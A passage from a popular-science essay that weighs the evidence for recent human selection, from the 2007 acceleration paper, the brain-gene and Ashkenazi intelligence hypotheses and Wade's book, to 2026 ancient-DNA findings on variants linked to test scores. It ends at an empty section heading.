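The DNA of living people preserves signs of past selection, including selection on traits that don't affect the skull. John Hawks, Eric Wang, Gregory Cochran, Henry Harpending and Robert Moyzis used those signs in *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* (2007) to argue that human evolution had become much faster in the last 40,000 years. Cochran and Harpending based their book *The 10,000 Year Explosion* on that result.

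### Dating an allele by its neighbours

A person's two copies of each chromosome swap pieces when the body makes eggs or sperm. A new mutation starts out on one chromosome, so at first everyone who inherits it also inherits the same long stretch of DNA around it. Over the generations, swapping shortens that stretch. A mutation that spreads by chance usually takes so long to become common that little of the original stretch remains around it. If a mutation is common and most copies still sit in the same long stretch, it probably spread fast, most likely because it helped its carriers. Geneticists call a rapid rise driven by such an advantage a *selective sweep*.

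The team searched HapMap, a catalogue of 3.9 million places where DNA varies among people with northern European, West African and East Asian ancestry. Hawks explained at the time that they wanted places where the DNA around one allele had hardly been swapped between chromosomes, while the DNA around the alternative had been swapped normally. They compared the two alleles because some parts of a chromosome rarely swap DNA, and there both alleles would sit in long unbroken stretches. They found more than 3,000 candidates among the Yoruba of Nigeria, more than 2,800 among Europeans and more than 2,300 among East Asians.

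The same stretches give a rough age for each mutation. Suppose swapping breaks a certain stretch once in every 400 times that a parent passes it on. After 400 generations, 37 per cent of the copies are still whole, and after 1,600 only 2 per cent are. So if 37 per cent are whole today, the mutation arose about 400 generations, or 11,600 years, ago. Many of the candidates dated from around 10,000 years ago, far fewer from 40,000 and fewer still from 80,000. The African sample had more of the older candidates.

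### Why the rate looked new

Those ages alone do not show an acceleration, because the method detects recent events more easily than old ones. The swapping of DNA between paired chromosomes erases the traces of old sweeps, and the team could only use alleles with frequencies between about 22 and 78 per cent. A strongly favoured allele passes through that range quickly, after which the method can no longer detect it.

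Hawks and his colleagues asked what would follow if the recent rate, which they estimated at about one favoured change every two years, had always held. Humans and chimpanzees have evolved separately for some six million years each, 12 million in all, so about six million favoured changes would separate them. In fact, only about 40,000 differences separate their proteins, and Hawks thought selection might account for a third of those, as well as some changes outside genes. If so many favoured alleles had spread through the whole population, people would also have less than a tenth of their actual genetic diversity, because a spreading allele carries neighbouring DNA with it and displaces the alternatives.

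Hawks concluded in 2007 that adaptive evolution had sped up about a hundredfold, but looking back in 2026 described the difference as roughly tenfold.

The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion depends on how many of the candidates were real sweeps. If only a tenth were real, the constant rate would still predict 600,000 favoured changes, which is far too many. But if only one in a hundred were real, it would predict 60,000, and most of the case for acceleration would be gone.

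The team offered two causes. One was new environments, with crops, crowded settlements, animals and the diseases that came with them. The other was population growth, which supplied more of the rare useful mutations. Hawks thought both were needed, since a large species in a stable environment may already be about as well adapted as it can be. Neither cause began with farming. People had long been moving into colder, higher and drier places, and hunter-gatherer populations in Africa had already been growing. If evolution did speed up, farming probably added to an acceleration already under way.

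Some of the publicity went further than the evidence. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison press release, Hawks said that people today differ more genetically from people of 5,000 years ago than those people differed from Neanderthals. That cannot be true of DNA as a whole, because the ancestors of Neanderthals had separated from ours hundreds of thousands of years earlier. At most, it could be true of the genetic changes that selection had favoured.

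### Were the sweeps real?

There were reasons for doubt from the start. A mutation that arose 10,000 years ago would need an advantage of roughly 2 to 4 per cent, depending on population size, to reach a frequency of 22 per cent today. Thousands of alleles with advantages anywhere near that size would mean a great deal of selection happening at once.

Population history can also leave the same pattern as a sweep. If a group shrinks to a few families and then grows again, a long stretch of DNA may become common because those families happened to carry it. Hawks now says that the statistical models of the time often assumed a population that had not changed. In *The Genetics of Human Adaptation*, Pritchard, Pickrell and Coop (2010) cited a list of 21 genome-wide searches for selection and noted that the results agreed poorly, even though many of the searches had used the same data.

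In *The Role of Geography in Human Adaptation* (2009), Coop, Pickrell and colleagues looked for alleles that are nearly universal on one continent and rare on another. There should be many of these if strong selection had often continued for long enough. Enough time had passed since Europeans and East Asians separated for a new allele with a 1 per cent advantage to spread through a whole population. Yet in all of HapMap they found just 13 protein-changing variants whose frequencies differed by more than 90 percentage points between the Yoruba and East Asians.

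Coop and his colleagues also looked at 938 people from 53 populations and found no variant with a very large difference in frequency between two closely related populations. Even the frequencies of alleles that selection almost certainly favoured seemed to follow ancestry more than environment. One allele for lighter skin, for example, is nearly universal in most of the sampled Eurasian populations west of the Himalayas, whatever their latitude. They concluded that selection had rarely been both strong and steady enough to spread a new mutation to everyone in a population.

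Two years later, in *Classic selective sweeps were rare in recent human evolution*, Hernandez, Kelley and colleagues tested the idea on 179 human genomes. A completed sweep leaves a trough in genetic diversity around the favoured mutation. Selection should mostly favour mutations that change a protein, rather than silent ones that leave it unchanged. If sweeps had been common, the troughs around protein-changing mutations should therefore be deeper. This is true in fruit flies, but in humans the troughs were about equally deep around both kinds. The likelier cause was selection removing harmful mutations, which also removes nearby variation.

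A study of wild mice, *Contributions of Protein-Coding and Regulatory Change to Adaptive Molecular Evolution*, found the same pattern as in humans but questioned the test. Troughs in diversity are about ten times as wide in mammals as in those flies, so the effects of neighbouring sites overlap and could hide real sweeps. A later paper, *Broad-scale variation in human genetic diversity levels is predicted by purifying selection*, makes the result harder to dismiss on those grounds. It fitted a detailed model of how the removal of harmful mutations affects diversity along the genome. Adding sweeps did not improve the fit, and the estimated share of changes that had swept through with a visible effect was about zero.

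Molly Przeworski, who worked on the 2011 study, told UChicago Medicine that such results should make people sceptical about how many of the reported sweeps would hold up. Hawks read the evidence differently. *Selective sweeps in humans* (Collins, 2012) quotes a comment in which Hawks agreed that completed sweeps were few but wrote that there were abundant signs of very recent, partial ones.

Hawks has the stronger argument on this point. The 2007 paper relied on the rarity of completed sweeps as evidence that the recent rate was new. An allele that rose from almost nothing to 40 per cent in the last ten thousand years would not appear in a search for near-universal differences between continents or for completed changes. But this only means that such searches did not refute the theory. Coop and colleagues accepted that partial sweeps might be common, perhaps because selection kept weakening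 before sweeps were complete, but also that earlier researchers might have greatly overestimated their number and strength. The genomes of living people could not show which explanation was right.

### Adaptation without sweeps

Pritchard and colleagues argued for alternatives to the classic sweep, in which a new mutation spreads quickly to everyone. They thought that for many traits, selection may have made many existing alleles slightly more common, as in the earlier worked example of a mental trait, and then weakened before those alleles reached everyone. Such *polygenic adaptation* can be fast because it doesn't require a new mutation. Adaptation at a single gene often doesn't require one either. In a calculation cited by the review, the geneticists Hermisson and Pennings found that if a change at any of about a thousand positions would help, a population of 10,000 is very likely to contain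 useful variation before the environment changes.

In *How much of human evolution was due to polygenic adaptation?*, Hawks quotes an example from Jonathan Pritchard and the geneticist Anna Di Rienzo. If 500 variants affect height, each copy of the taller version adds 2 mm, and every taller version becomes 10 percentage points more common, average height rises by 20 cm. No allele in this example comes close to a 90-point difference between populations or completes a sweep, so Coop's and Hernandez's tests would both miss the change. The 2007 method would miss it too, because the alleles are old and swapping has long since mixed the DNA around them.

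Hawks agreed that selection usually starts with existing variation but doubted that the changes would be spread so evenly across alleles. Alleles differ in the size of their effects, and the few with large effects would account for much of the change in a trait. Some could hardly change in frequency because they also affect other traits under selection. A rare allele with a large effect could still rise in frequency in a way that looked like an ordinary sweep.

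Cognitive traits depend on thousands of variants, so polygenic adaptation matters more than sweeps in the debate about minds. The shortage of sweeps is therefore very weak evidence that those traits stayed the same. To detect polygenic adaptation, geneticists needed to measure small changes in variant frequency directly, in the DNA of people who lived before, during and after the shift to farming.

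### Hawks's verdict in 2026

By 2026 researchers had enough ancient genomes to test whether selection sped up after farming began. According to the Broad Institute, Akbari and colleagues found that it did in West Eurasia. Hawks thinks this confirms the 2007 model.

The old paper's most quoted estimate was that selection had affected roughly one gene in seven in the last 40,000 years. Hawks now concedes that the data behind it were unsatisfactory. The team could say little about how population history had affected the long shared stretches of DNA, which may have raised the estimate. They also could not detect selection on existing variants, which lowered it. Hawks always believed that the true share was large but was not sure the estimate was right even to within a factor of ten.

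Hawks was therefore surprised when the new study implied selection on about one gene in six, after projecting from the several hundred signals it had detected to those it had probably missed. The agreement with the 2007 estimate is less impressive than it looks, because the old estimate covered 40,000 years, three continents and new mutations, while the new one covers about 10,000 years in one region and mostly involves variants that already existed. The 2007 estimate may also have contained two large errors that cancelled out. The new evidence supports the claim that selection has recently been widespread. It gives less support to the idea that population growth was a main cause, since a larger supply of mutations does not explain selection on variants that people already carried.

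The 2007 paper's claim that strong selection began somewhat earlier in Africa is still hard to test, because DNA survives poorly in hot climates and few ancient African genomes are available. Ancient DNA from East Asia shows a pattern similar to West Eurasia's.

### From genes to minds

Cochran and Harpending thought that such widespread selection had almost certainly affected minds too. Farming changed how people had to behave as well as what they ate, and many genes are active in the brain. *Darwin in Mind*, a 2011 critique of evolutionary psychology, similarly argued that new genetic research had undermined the assumption that human minds had not had time to change since the Ice Age.

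This correctly answers the objection that there wasn't time, but it is weak evidence that minds did change. Some of the candidate regions contain genes that are active in the nervous system, but the genome scans provided little other evidence about minds. Coop and his colleagues pointed out that for most such signals nobody knew what the allele did, and often not even which gene selection had acted on. A gene active in the brain may also be active in the gut or the immune system. The scans also didn't show the direction of any effect, so an allele that affected attention could have made people more patient or less patient. No genetic data supported Cochran and Harpending's claim that farming bred harder-working and more self-denying people. Their more specific case about Ashkenazi Jews drew on occupations, test scores and inherited diseases instead of on the scans.

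The best-understood examples of recent selection involve malaria, milk and sunlight, and each has a separate cause. Malaria kills children who lack resistance to it, whether or not their society also rewards planning. A population's blood and skin traits can therefore evolve quickly while its average memory ability stays the same. Selection on skin colour and milk digestion is also easier to detect. Around 25 genes strongly influence skin colour, and lifelong milk digestion can depend on a single mutation, so selection on either trait causes large changes in how common particular variants are. If equally strong selection acted on a trait influenced by thousands of variants, each variant's frequency would change so little that the 2007 method would detect almost nothing.

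Hawks thinks behaviour mattered. In the 2026 account, the people who left the most descendants helped larger groups function, put up with poor food and looked after half-wild animals. But Hawks treats these mainly as choices, and says any genotypes slightly correlated with them "went along for the ride". Hawks has also been cautious about genetic claims concerning the brain. When another team dated variants associated with human traits and inferred that the brain had evolved recently, Hawks warned in 2023 that the inference might not hold up.

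## Were particular genes or groups shown to have been selected for intelligence?

Few of the alleles in those genome scans had a known function, let alone one in the brain. In 2005, two groups of researchers made narrower claims that were easier to test, one about two genes that help build the brain and the other about Ashkenazi Jews, whose ancestors lived in medieval Germany and France and later in eastern Europe.

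### Two brain genes

Bruce Lahn's genetics laboratory at the University of Chicago studied the genes *microcephalin* and *ASPM*. A person who inherits two broken copies of either gene has microcephaly, an abnormally small brain. When the broken gene is *microcephalin*, the adult brain is typically about 400 cc, a third of normal size or less, though its structure is normal. Both genes had also changed quickly during the evolution of apes and humans, so Lahn's team asked whether selection was still acting on them.

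Evans, Gilbert and colleagues (2005), in *Microcephalin, a Gene Regulating Brain Size, Continues to Evolve Adaptively in Humans*, sequenced part of microcephalin in 89 people from around the world, 178 copies in all. One version made up 33 per cent of the copies, and none of the other 85 exceeded about 6 per cent. The common version and closely related versions together made up 70 per cent.

The team dated this family of versions by counting mutations. Humans and chimpanzees differ at 1.36 per cent of the positions in this region, after each evolved separately for about six million years. At that rate, the stretch they sequenced gains a mutation about every 38,000 years. The 94 copies they used had gained 93 mutations since their common ancestor, or about one each, so that ancestor lived about 37,000 years ago. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 14,000 to 60,000 years.

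To test for selection, the researchers simulated populations without it. In the real sample, 18 of the 89 people carried two copies of the common version. That never happened in five million simulations of a population that shrank severely and then grew. A companion paper from the same laboratory, based on 90 people, reported an even younger variant of ASPM, with an estimated age of 5,800 years and an interval from 500 to 14,000 years.

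UChicago Medicine's press release, *University of Chicago researchers find human brain still evolving* (2005), noted that the microcephalin variant arose around the same time as art and religion, and the ASPM variant around the time of the first civilisation, in Mesopotamia. The dates are too uncertain for these matches to mean much, since the ASPM estimate ranges from before farming to around the time of Columbus. Lahn warned that the variants might have nothing to do with intelligence. The microcephalin paper said selection might have acted on personality, motor control or mental illness, or on something outside the brain.

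The microcephalin variant was rarer in sub-Saharan Africa than elsewhere, and the ASPM variant was most common in Europe, the Middle East, North Africa and South Asia. Lahn said the favoured variants of the next two brain genes might turn out to be more common in Asia or Africa. These regional differences could matter for ability only if the variants affected it.

### What later tests found

Evans and colleagues simulated nine population histories. In some the population grew, and in others it was divided into groups, but none included both, though that combination is realistic. Currat (2006), in *Comment on 'Ongoing Adaptive Evolution of ASPM'*, showed that growth and geographical spread together can produce the same patterns without selection. Each new settlement has only a few founders, so an allele can become common across a whole region by chance.

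Yu, Hill and colleagues (2007), in *Comment on "Ongoing Adaptive Evolution of ASPM"*, compared ASPM with many other genes in real people instead of with simulations, and found nothing unusual about its variation. David Reich worked on the comment, as did Eric Wang and Robert Moyzis, who argued in the same year that human evolution had sped up, so the critics did not doubt recent selection in general.

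In 2006 a team led by Roger Woods scanned the brains of 120 healthy people and found that no version of either gene was consistently linked to a larger or smaller brain, according to Science News' *Evolving genes may not size up brain*. *Investigation of MCPH1 G37995C and ASPM A44871G polymorphisms and brain size*, published in 2007, found no significant association between the variants and brain size in another 118 people.

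Studies using intelligence tests also found no link. Rushton, Vernon and Bons (2007), in *No evidence that polymorphisms of brain regulator genes Microcephalin and ASPM are associated*, tested 644 Canadian adults and measured the heads of 239 of them. Neither gene was related to test scores or head size. Rushton believed that races differ genetically in intelligence, so he had no motive to miss a link. Lahn's own group took part in the largest study. Mekel-Bobrov, Posthuma and colleagues (2007), in *The ongoing adaptive evolution of ASPM and Microcephalin is not explained by increased intelligence*, combined five samples totalling 2,393 people and found no detectable link between IQ and the favoured variant of either gene.

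None of these studies could rule out a tiny effect. Rushton and his colleagues had a good chance of detecting a variant that explained 2 per cent of the variation in scores, but they said a typical variant explains about 0.1 per cent.

For ASPM, though, a tiny effect on intelligence would not have been enough to explain the variant's spread. To rise from a single copy to about 30 per cent in 5,800 years, or 200 generations, the variant would have needed an advantage of roughly 5 per cent. A sample of 2,393 people should reveal an effect of about 1.5 IQ points per copy, or a tenth of an SD. If the variant spread because of a smaller effect on intelligence, people one SD above average must have had at least 50 per cent more surviving children than average, compared with 2 per cent more in the earlier worked example of mild selection. The microcephalin variant had much longer to spread and needed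 an advantage of less than 1 per cent, so a small effect on intelligence is harder to rule out for that variant.

The review *Genes, Cognition, and Communication* uses the episode to warn against reasoning from a disorder to the general population. A car won't run with a severed fuel line, but that doesn't mean fuel lines explain why some cars are faster than others. Lahn's team had good grounds for thinking that the brain needs both genes, but they had no evidence that the common variants affected it, and they found none when they looked.

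### The Ashkenazi hypothesis

In *Natural History of Ashkenazi Intelligence* (2005), Cochran, Hardy and Harpending argued that medieval occupations had selected for intelligence among Ashkenazi Jews. They put the average Ashkenazi IQ at 112 to 115, although they cited a review that found an advantage of only half a standard deviation, or 7 to 8 points. They claimed that Jews from the Mediterranean and the Middle East have no similar advantage, and concluded that the cause must be something particular to northern Europe.

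They proposed that the work Ashkenazi Jews did had selected for intelligence. From about 800 to 1650, they wrote, most Ashkenazi Jews were merchants, moneylenders, tax collectors or estate managers, while nearly everyone around them farmed. In the registers of Roussillon from around 1270, almost 80 per cent of 228 Jewish men appear as lenders. People who were good with words and numbers would have prospered in these jobs, and prosperous families raised more children. Few outsiders married in, so the favoured alleles stayed within the community. Christian merchants may have faced similar selection, but they married into a population of farmers, which diluted its effects.

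Their arithmetic uses the breeder's equation. If the richest tenth have twice the usual number of surviving children, the average parent is 0.16 SD richer than the average person. If income and IQ correlate at 0.4, as in the modern United States, the average parent is also 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.064 SD more intelligent, or about one IQ point. With a heritability of 0.8, the children's average rises by 0.8 of a point. After 20 generations of 25 years, it has risen by 16 points.

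The calculation shows that the idea is possible, but the result depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured for medieval Jews. If the correlation was 0.2 and the heritability 0.5, the rise would have been only about 5 points. Many people inherited their wealth, which would have weakened the link between income and ability. The evidence on family size is also thin. The paper's most concrete example is a 1764 census of the town of Brody, where homeowners' households had 1.2 children per adult and tenants' had 0.6. But according to the paper itself, much of the selection had ended by then.

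Modern test scores cannot show that a group was selected for intelligence, because they do not show why groups differ. Cochran and colleagues themselves report that scores in many countries rose by about five points per decade in the twentieth century. A rise of 15 points in thirty years is far too fast to be genetic. They reply that all groups gained equally, so whatever caused the rise cannot explain the differences between groups. But that rules out only one environmental cause. The groups could still have differed in schooling, occupation or family life.

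### The appeal to inherited diseases

The most original part of the paper concerns diseases that are unusually common among Ashkenazi Jews. In Tay-Sachs, Gaucher and Niemann-Pick disease, cells cannot properly break down certain fats called sphingolipids, which build up in the body. A child who inherits two copies of the Tay-Sachs mutation dies young, but a carrier, with one copy, is healthy. The familiar parallel is sickle-cell disease, where one copy of the mutation protects against malaria, so selection keeps it common even though two copies cause serious illness.

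Cochran and colleagues proposed that carriers in this case benefited from higher intelligence. In laboratory experiments, the fat that builds up in Gaucher disease made rat nerve cells grow longer and more branched fibres. Cochran's group predicted that carriers of the sphingolipid mutations would score about 5 IQ points higher than other people.

They offered two further pieces of evidence. One was a list of 302 Gaucher patients from a clinic in Jerusalem. They expected six of the 255 patients who were neither students nor retired to be engineers or scientists, but 37 were. They said the list included essentially every patient in Israel, but by their own figures about one Ashkenazi Jew in 1,300 has two copies of a Gaucher mutation, which would mean well over a thousand people in Israel. Many people with two copies have mild symptoms or none, and educated people may have been more likely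 to get a diagnosis. The patients also had two copies, while the theory is mainly about people with one.

The other piece of evidence was that the mutations cluster in particular biochemical pathways, which chance alone would not favour. Of the 21 genes with mutations common in Ashkenazi Jews, three help process sphingolipids and four help repair DNA. Only 50 of about 24,000 human genes are in the sphingolipid group, so a random set of 21 would usually contain none. But the fair comparison is with genes known to cause inherited disease, not with all human genes. Doctors had found many sphingolipid disorders because a missing enzyme causes a recognisable illness.

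Even if carriers score 5 points higher, the disease mutations explain little of the supposed group difference. The paper estimates that 15 per cent of Ashkenazi Jews carry at least one of the sphingolipid or DNA-repair mutations, so an extra 5 points for each carrier would raise the group's average by less than one point. The rest of the difference would have to come from many other variants, and the paper identifies none that could account for it.

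The paper proposed a good test: comparing the intelligence of carriers with that of their non-carrier brothers and sisters. Siblings share a home and a community, so a consistent difference would be hard to explain except as an effect of the gene. The paper included no such data, and apparently nobody has published the comparison since.

### Founders and chance

The main alternative explanation for the diseases is a population *bottleneck*, a period when few people left descendants. A rare mutation carried by one of 50 founders starts at a frequency of 1 per cent in the new population, even if it gives no advantage. Cochran and colleagues recognised that a bottleneck would threaten their theory, and wrote that there was no evidence of one.

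There is now strong evidence that Ashkenazi Jews went through a population bottleneck. In *Genome-wide data from medieval German Jews* (2022), Waldman, Backenroth and colleagues looked at long stretches of DNA that people who aren't closely related share because they descend from the same few ancestors. The pattern in 637 living Ashkenazi Jews fits a bottleneck that began about 1,000 years ago and lasted some 20 generations. During that time, gene frequencies drifted as if the population had only about 1,600 breeding members.

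The team also obtained DNA from the teeth of 33 people buried in the Jewish cemetery at Erfurt, in central Germany, in the fourteenth century. Of the 31 who were not close relatives, 11 shared a maternal lineage that is almost absent among non-Jews. Eight people carried a total of 11 mutations that cause disease in Ashkenazi Jews today. The Erfurt group had gone through an even narrower bottleneck than the modern data implied, perhaps because medieval Jews were divided into communities with different histories.

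*Genomes from a medieval mass burial* describes still earlier remains, from six people found in a well in Norwich who were probably victims of antisemitic violence in 1190. They carried four alleles linked to Ashkenazi diseases, and simulations suggested that such alleles were already fairly common. If occupational selection made them common, it had only about a dozen generations to do so.

Cochran and colleagues missed the bottleneck because their test was too weak. They compared average genetic diversity, which was 0.148 for Ashkenazi Jews and 0.150 for Europeans, with standard errors of about 0.004. A population of 1,600 loses about one part in 3,200 of its diversity each generation, so 20 generations would remove about 0.6 per cent, or 0.001, which is far too small a change for them to detect.

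They also ran simulations in which a single Tay-Sachs mutation had at most a 1 per cent chance of reaching its present frequency by luck. But the simulated bottlenecks were at around AD 70 and 1350, not 1000. The founders would also have carried many different harmful mutations. Even if each had little chance of becoming common, a few probably would, and doctors later noticed those.

A bottleneck does not rule out selection, since the same mutations could have become common partly by chance and partly because they helped carriers. EvMed Review cites a 2008 genome comparison that found likely signs of both in Ashkenazi Jews. But once chance can explain the frequencies, the diseases are no longer good evidence that selection favoured intelligence. The broader idea that selection acted on thousands of ordinary variants doesn't depend on the diseases, but there is very little evidence for it.

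Polygenic scores have added little evidence. In 2019 the psychologist Curtis Dunkel and colleagues reported that Jewish participants in a long-running Wisconsin study, of whom there were only about fifty, had higher polygenic scores for education and cognitive ability than Catholics and Lutherans. The sociologist Jeremy Freese and colleagues replied that the difference could not support a causal conclusion. Ashkenazi Jews differ from other Americans of European descent at many places in the genome because of ancestry and the bottleneck. Such differences can raise or lower a group's score without affecting anyone's ability, so polygenic scores cannot rank populations.

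### *A Troublesome Inheritance*

Nicholas Wade, a former science reporter at the *New York Times*, extended this kind of argument to the whole world in *A Troublesome Inheritance* (2014). Wade argued that races are real biological categories, that recent selection had made them differ somewhat in social behaviour, and that this helped explain why some societies became richer or built stronger institutions. The book drew on the Ashkenazi hypothesis and Gregory Clark's account of England. Wade said in the book that its later chapters were speculative.

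Wade's theory lacked evidence at several points. To support it, researchers would have to find genetic variants that affect something like trust or thrift, show that selection had changed how common they were by different amounts in different populations, and show that the resulting difference in behaviour was large enough to affect institutions. Countries also differ in their laws, wealth, schools and neighbours, any of which could produce the same differences in behaviour.

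In August 2014 the *New York Times* printed a letter from geneticists and biologists who objected to Wade's use of their research. They accused him of combining an inaccurate account of their findings with speculation about IQ scores, political institutions and economic development, and wrote that population genetics gave his conjectures "no support". Coop, Eisen and colleagues organised the letter, including Molly Przeworski, whose doubts about selective sweeps were discussed earlier. It had 139 signatories when it appeared, according to Violent Metaphors' *Genetics professors unite in criticism of Nicholas Wade's book*, and Portside later counted 143.

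According to Scientific American, Wade replied that the letter was "driven by politics, not science". He was confident that most of the signatories had not read the book and were reacting to a slanted summary. He also said he had asked Coop and Michael Eisen for a list of errors so he could correct them in later editions.

The signatories included researchers whose work Wade had cited, and who were well placed to judge what that work had shown, though some signatories may well not have read the book. By 2014 geneticists had found no variant that selection had made more common in one population than another because of its effect on intelligence or social behaviour.

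## What do ancient genomes show about variants linked to test scores today?

When geneticists answered Wade in 2014, nobody had used ancient DNA to search the whole genome for selection. The first search, in 2015, found 12 selected *loci* (places in the genome), and a large one in 2024 found 21. In April 2026 Akbari and colleagues reported 479, and also reported that alleles linked to higher test scores today had become more common. They used DNA from 6,438 living people and 15,836 ancient West Eurasians, who lived over a span of 18,000 years. The data for 10,016 of the ancient people were new.

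### How the test works

Migration is the main problem for any such study, because its effects can look like selection. Earlier researchers often treated each later population as a mixture of earlier ones, calculated what frequency an allele should have in the mixture, and looked for alleles far from that value. This works best with DNA from the true ancestral populations, which researchers rarely have. Akbari and his colleagues did without named ancestral populations. Their method has three steps:

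1. They measured how similar each person's genome was to every other person's. People with similar ancestry have similar genomes, so these comparisons describe population history without anyone having to reconstruct it.
2. For each of 9.7 million variants, they estimated how much of the difference in allele frequency between groups this similarity explained.
3. They added the date at which each person lived and tested whether it improved the prediction.

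Suppose an allele has a frequency of 20 per cent among early farmers and 60 per cent among steppe herders. A village with equal ancestry from both should have a frequency of 40 per cent. If villages with that mixture have 40 per cent in 2500 BC, 45 per cent in 1500 BC and 50 per cent in 500 BC, ancestry cannot explain the rise. In one district the rise could still be chance, but that becomes unlikely if the allele also rises in Spain, Anatolia and Scandinavia.

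In symbols, the model is:

ln(p/(1−p)) = a + st + g

Here p is the allele's frequency, t is time, a is a constant, and g accounts for ancestry and drift. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the allele's odds. Constant selection multiplies the odds by the same factor each generation, so their logarithm follows a straight line with slope s. The team counted time in units of two generations, so s is roughly the advantage of having two copies of the allele rather than none. The odds therefore grow by a fraction of about s/2 per generation.

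Hawks compares the method to finding asteroids by looking for bright spots that move against the stars, when some of the stars are moving too. He also points out that its main weakness is assuming that s stays constant. If selection favoured an allele for 4,000 years and then opposed it for 4,000, the fitted line could be flat. The TYK2 variant became more common and then rarer, so the team had to split its history at the peak and test each part separately.

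### How many loci?

The count depends on how strong the evidence for each locus has to be. Akbari and colleagues measured how many standard errors each allele's s lay from zero. For the median variant, the square of that number was 4.75 times what chance alone would produce. Geneticists often correct for such an excess by shrinking every result until the median variant matches chance, which here would have set the threshold at about 12 standard errors. The team argued that this was too strict because most of the genome lies close to something under selection, which makes the median variant a poor guide to what chance produces.

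The team set the threshold for selection using data from living people. The stronger a variant's sign of selection, the more likely it was to be associated with some trait in the UK Biobank. The rate of such associations rose until the sign of selection reached 8.23 standard errors, then levelled off at about five times the rate for random variants. If many false results had remained above that point, a stricter threshold should have removed some of them and raised the rate further. The 479 loci passed this threshold, and the team puts the probability of selection at each above 99 per cent. Simulations of European history without directional selection did not produce the pattern the team used to set the threshold.

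Colbran and colleagues used the usual correction and found 31 loci, 24 of them in Europe. Their European results ranked loci in a similar order to other scans, and most of the difference in the number of loci came from the threshold. Even in Europe, their search had only about an even chance of detecting an allele with a 2 per cent advantage, and the median selection coefficient among Akbari's loci is 0.86 per cent. The two studies therefore conflict less than their counts of 31 and 479 suggest, though the larger count depends on an unusual calibration.

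Earlier scans had reported 38 loci outside the *HLA region*, a dense cluster of immune genes, but only 18 of them passed the new test. Akbari and colleagues attribute most of the failures to population mixing that the older methods had not fully corrected for.

An allele with the median selection coefficient would rise from 10 to about 33 per cent in ten thousand years. Some alleles changed faster. The main genetic risk factor for coeliac disease went from almost nothing to about 20 per cent in the last 4,000 years. A mutation that protects against HIV rose from about 2 to 8 per cent between 6,000 and 2,000 years ago, too early to have been caused by the Black Death, as geneticists once proposed. The Broad Institute says it is not yet clear what made each of the selected genes useful in prehistory.

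### Why completed sweeps are still rare

Hundreds of selected alleles seem to conflict with the earlier finding that few mutations have recently swept through whole populations. At the median s, an allele would rise from 10 to 90 per cent in 30,000 years, so steady selection since the Ice Age should have left far more near-complete differences between continents than the handful Coop and his colleagues found.

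Akbari and colleagues conclude that selection on most of these alleles has varied over time. They compared the age of each favoured mutation with the time it would have needed to reach its present frequency at the estimated strength of selection, s. About a third of the favoured alleles are the older version of that stretch of DNA rather than new mutations. Another third are mutations roughly ten times older than they would be if they had spread at that rate from the start. At most a third could be classic sweeps, and those are still unfinished. They also think selection intensified as people's diets and ways of life changed.

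Mixing between populations may also have hidden some older sweeps. If every early farmer carried an allele that was rare among hunter-gatherers, the descendants of both groups would have both versions, and the sweep would no longer look complete. *The persistence and loss of hard selective sweeps amid admixture* describes a search for such cases in 708 Europeans who lived between about 6,500 and 1,350 years ago.

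Akbari and colleagues estimate from 1,000 randomly chosen variants that directional selection accounts for only 2.16 per cent of the change in allele frequencies, with a standard error of 0.11. Migration, drift and selection that kept changing direction produced the rest. Because the genome has millions of variants, 2 per cent of the change is enough for thousands of selected loci, and the team projects at least 3,800. But when 98 per cent of the change has other causes, even a small error in accounting for ancestry could look like selection, a problem that matters most for traits that depend on thousands of tiny changes.

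### The rise in test-score alleles

The individual loci provide little evidence about minds. Compared with what one would expect by chance, variants with clear signs of selection account for three to eight times as much of the genetic influence on blood, immune and inflammatory traits, but only about the expected amount for mental and psychiatric traits. Selection on immune and metabolic traits also grew stronger in the Bronze Age, which means that much of the acceleration Hawks welcomed concerns disease and diet.

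One would expect this even if selection had acted on cognition. In the earlier example of a mental trait affected by 10,000 variants, each variant had an advantage of 0.0002 per copy, or 0.04 per cent in Akbari's units. The standard error for a common variant is 0.17 per cent, so an advantage that small can't be detected in any single variant, and researchers have to add up many of them.

Akbari and colleagues used 563 GWAS to calculate polygenic scores for every ancient person, then tested whether scores still changed with date after allowing for genetic similarity. They ran two more tests on each trait. One used only the direction of each allele's effect on the trait, not its size. The other measured the correlation across the genome between the variants' effects and their selection coefficients. Forty-four of the 563 passed all three tests.

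Height shows how much the correction for ancestry matters. Without it, the probability that chance would produce such a large change in the genetic score for height over time (the *P value*) was 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹. With it, the P value was 0.21, which is no evidence of selection. Geneticists had good reason to distrust results for height in particular, since earlier claims of selection on it had turned out to reflect population structure.

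The table gives the corrected change over ten thousand years for some of the traits that passed. The unit is the SD of the score among living people, and the standard errors are between 0.10 and 0.13.

| Trait in living people | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| Lighter skin | +1.80 SD |
| Household income | +1.12 SD |
| Faster walking pace | +0.87 SD |
| Intelligence-test score | +0.74 SD |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 SD |
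| Smoking | −0.68 SD |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 SD |
| Body fat | −1.04 SD |

These are SDs of the genetic score, so a rise of 0.74 does not mean people gained 0.74 SD, or 11 IQ points, in ability. The paper also warns that nobody could have measured test scores, income or schooling in societies without writing, where most of this selection took place.

Ten thousand years is about 345 generations, so the test-score figure is 0.0021 SD per generation. Very weak selection would produce this change. A polygenic score is a sum of alleles, and children's scores on average equal the mean of their parents' scores, so h² in the breeder's equation is 1 and the response equals the selection differential. People one SD above average on the score would have had about 0.2 per cent more surviving children than average, a tenth of the advantage in the earlier example of mild selection.

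To see when selection happened, the team repeated the test in overlapping 2,000-year windows, leaving out living people. Most of the selection on test scores, income and schooling came before about 2,000 years ago, and afterwards the estimates tend towards zero. If the whole rise happened in the first 8,000 years, the rate was about 0.0027 SD per generation. But each window covers nearly seventy generations, so a brief burst of selection, or a rise followed by a fall, would be hard to detect.

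Akbari and colleagues also measured how many loci the result depends on. They removed regions of the genome one at a time, starting with the one that contributed most, and repeated the test after each removal until the result was no longer significant. This took between 449 and 1,056 loci for the three traits, compared with 79 for skin colour. The rise therefore does not depend on a few unusual genes that happen to affect the brain. It could still be an error, because uncorrected population structure would also affect many loci.

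Alleles associated with brain volume showed no trend on any of the tests. Brain volume and schooling have a genetic correlation of 0.26, so selection that raised the schooling score by 0.63 SD would be expected to raise the brain-volume score by only about 0.26 × 0.63, or 0.16 SD. A change that small would probably have gone undetected if the standard error was similar to those for the other traits.

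### Two checks on the result

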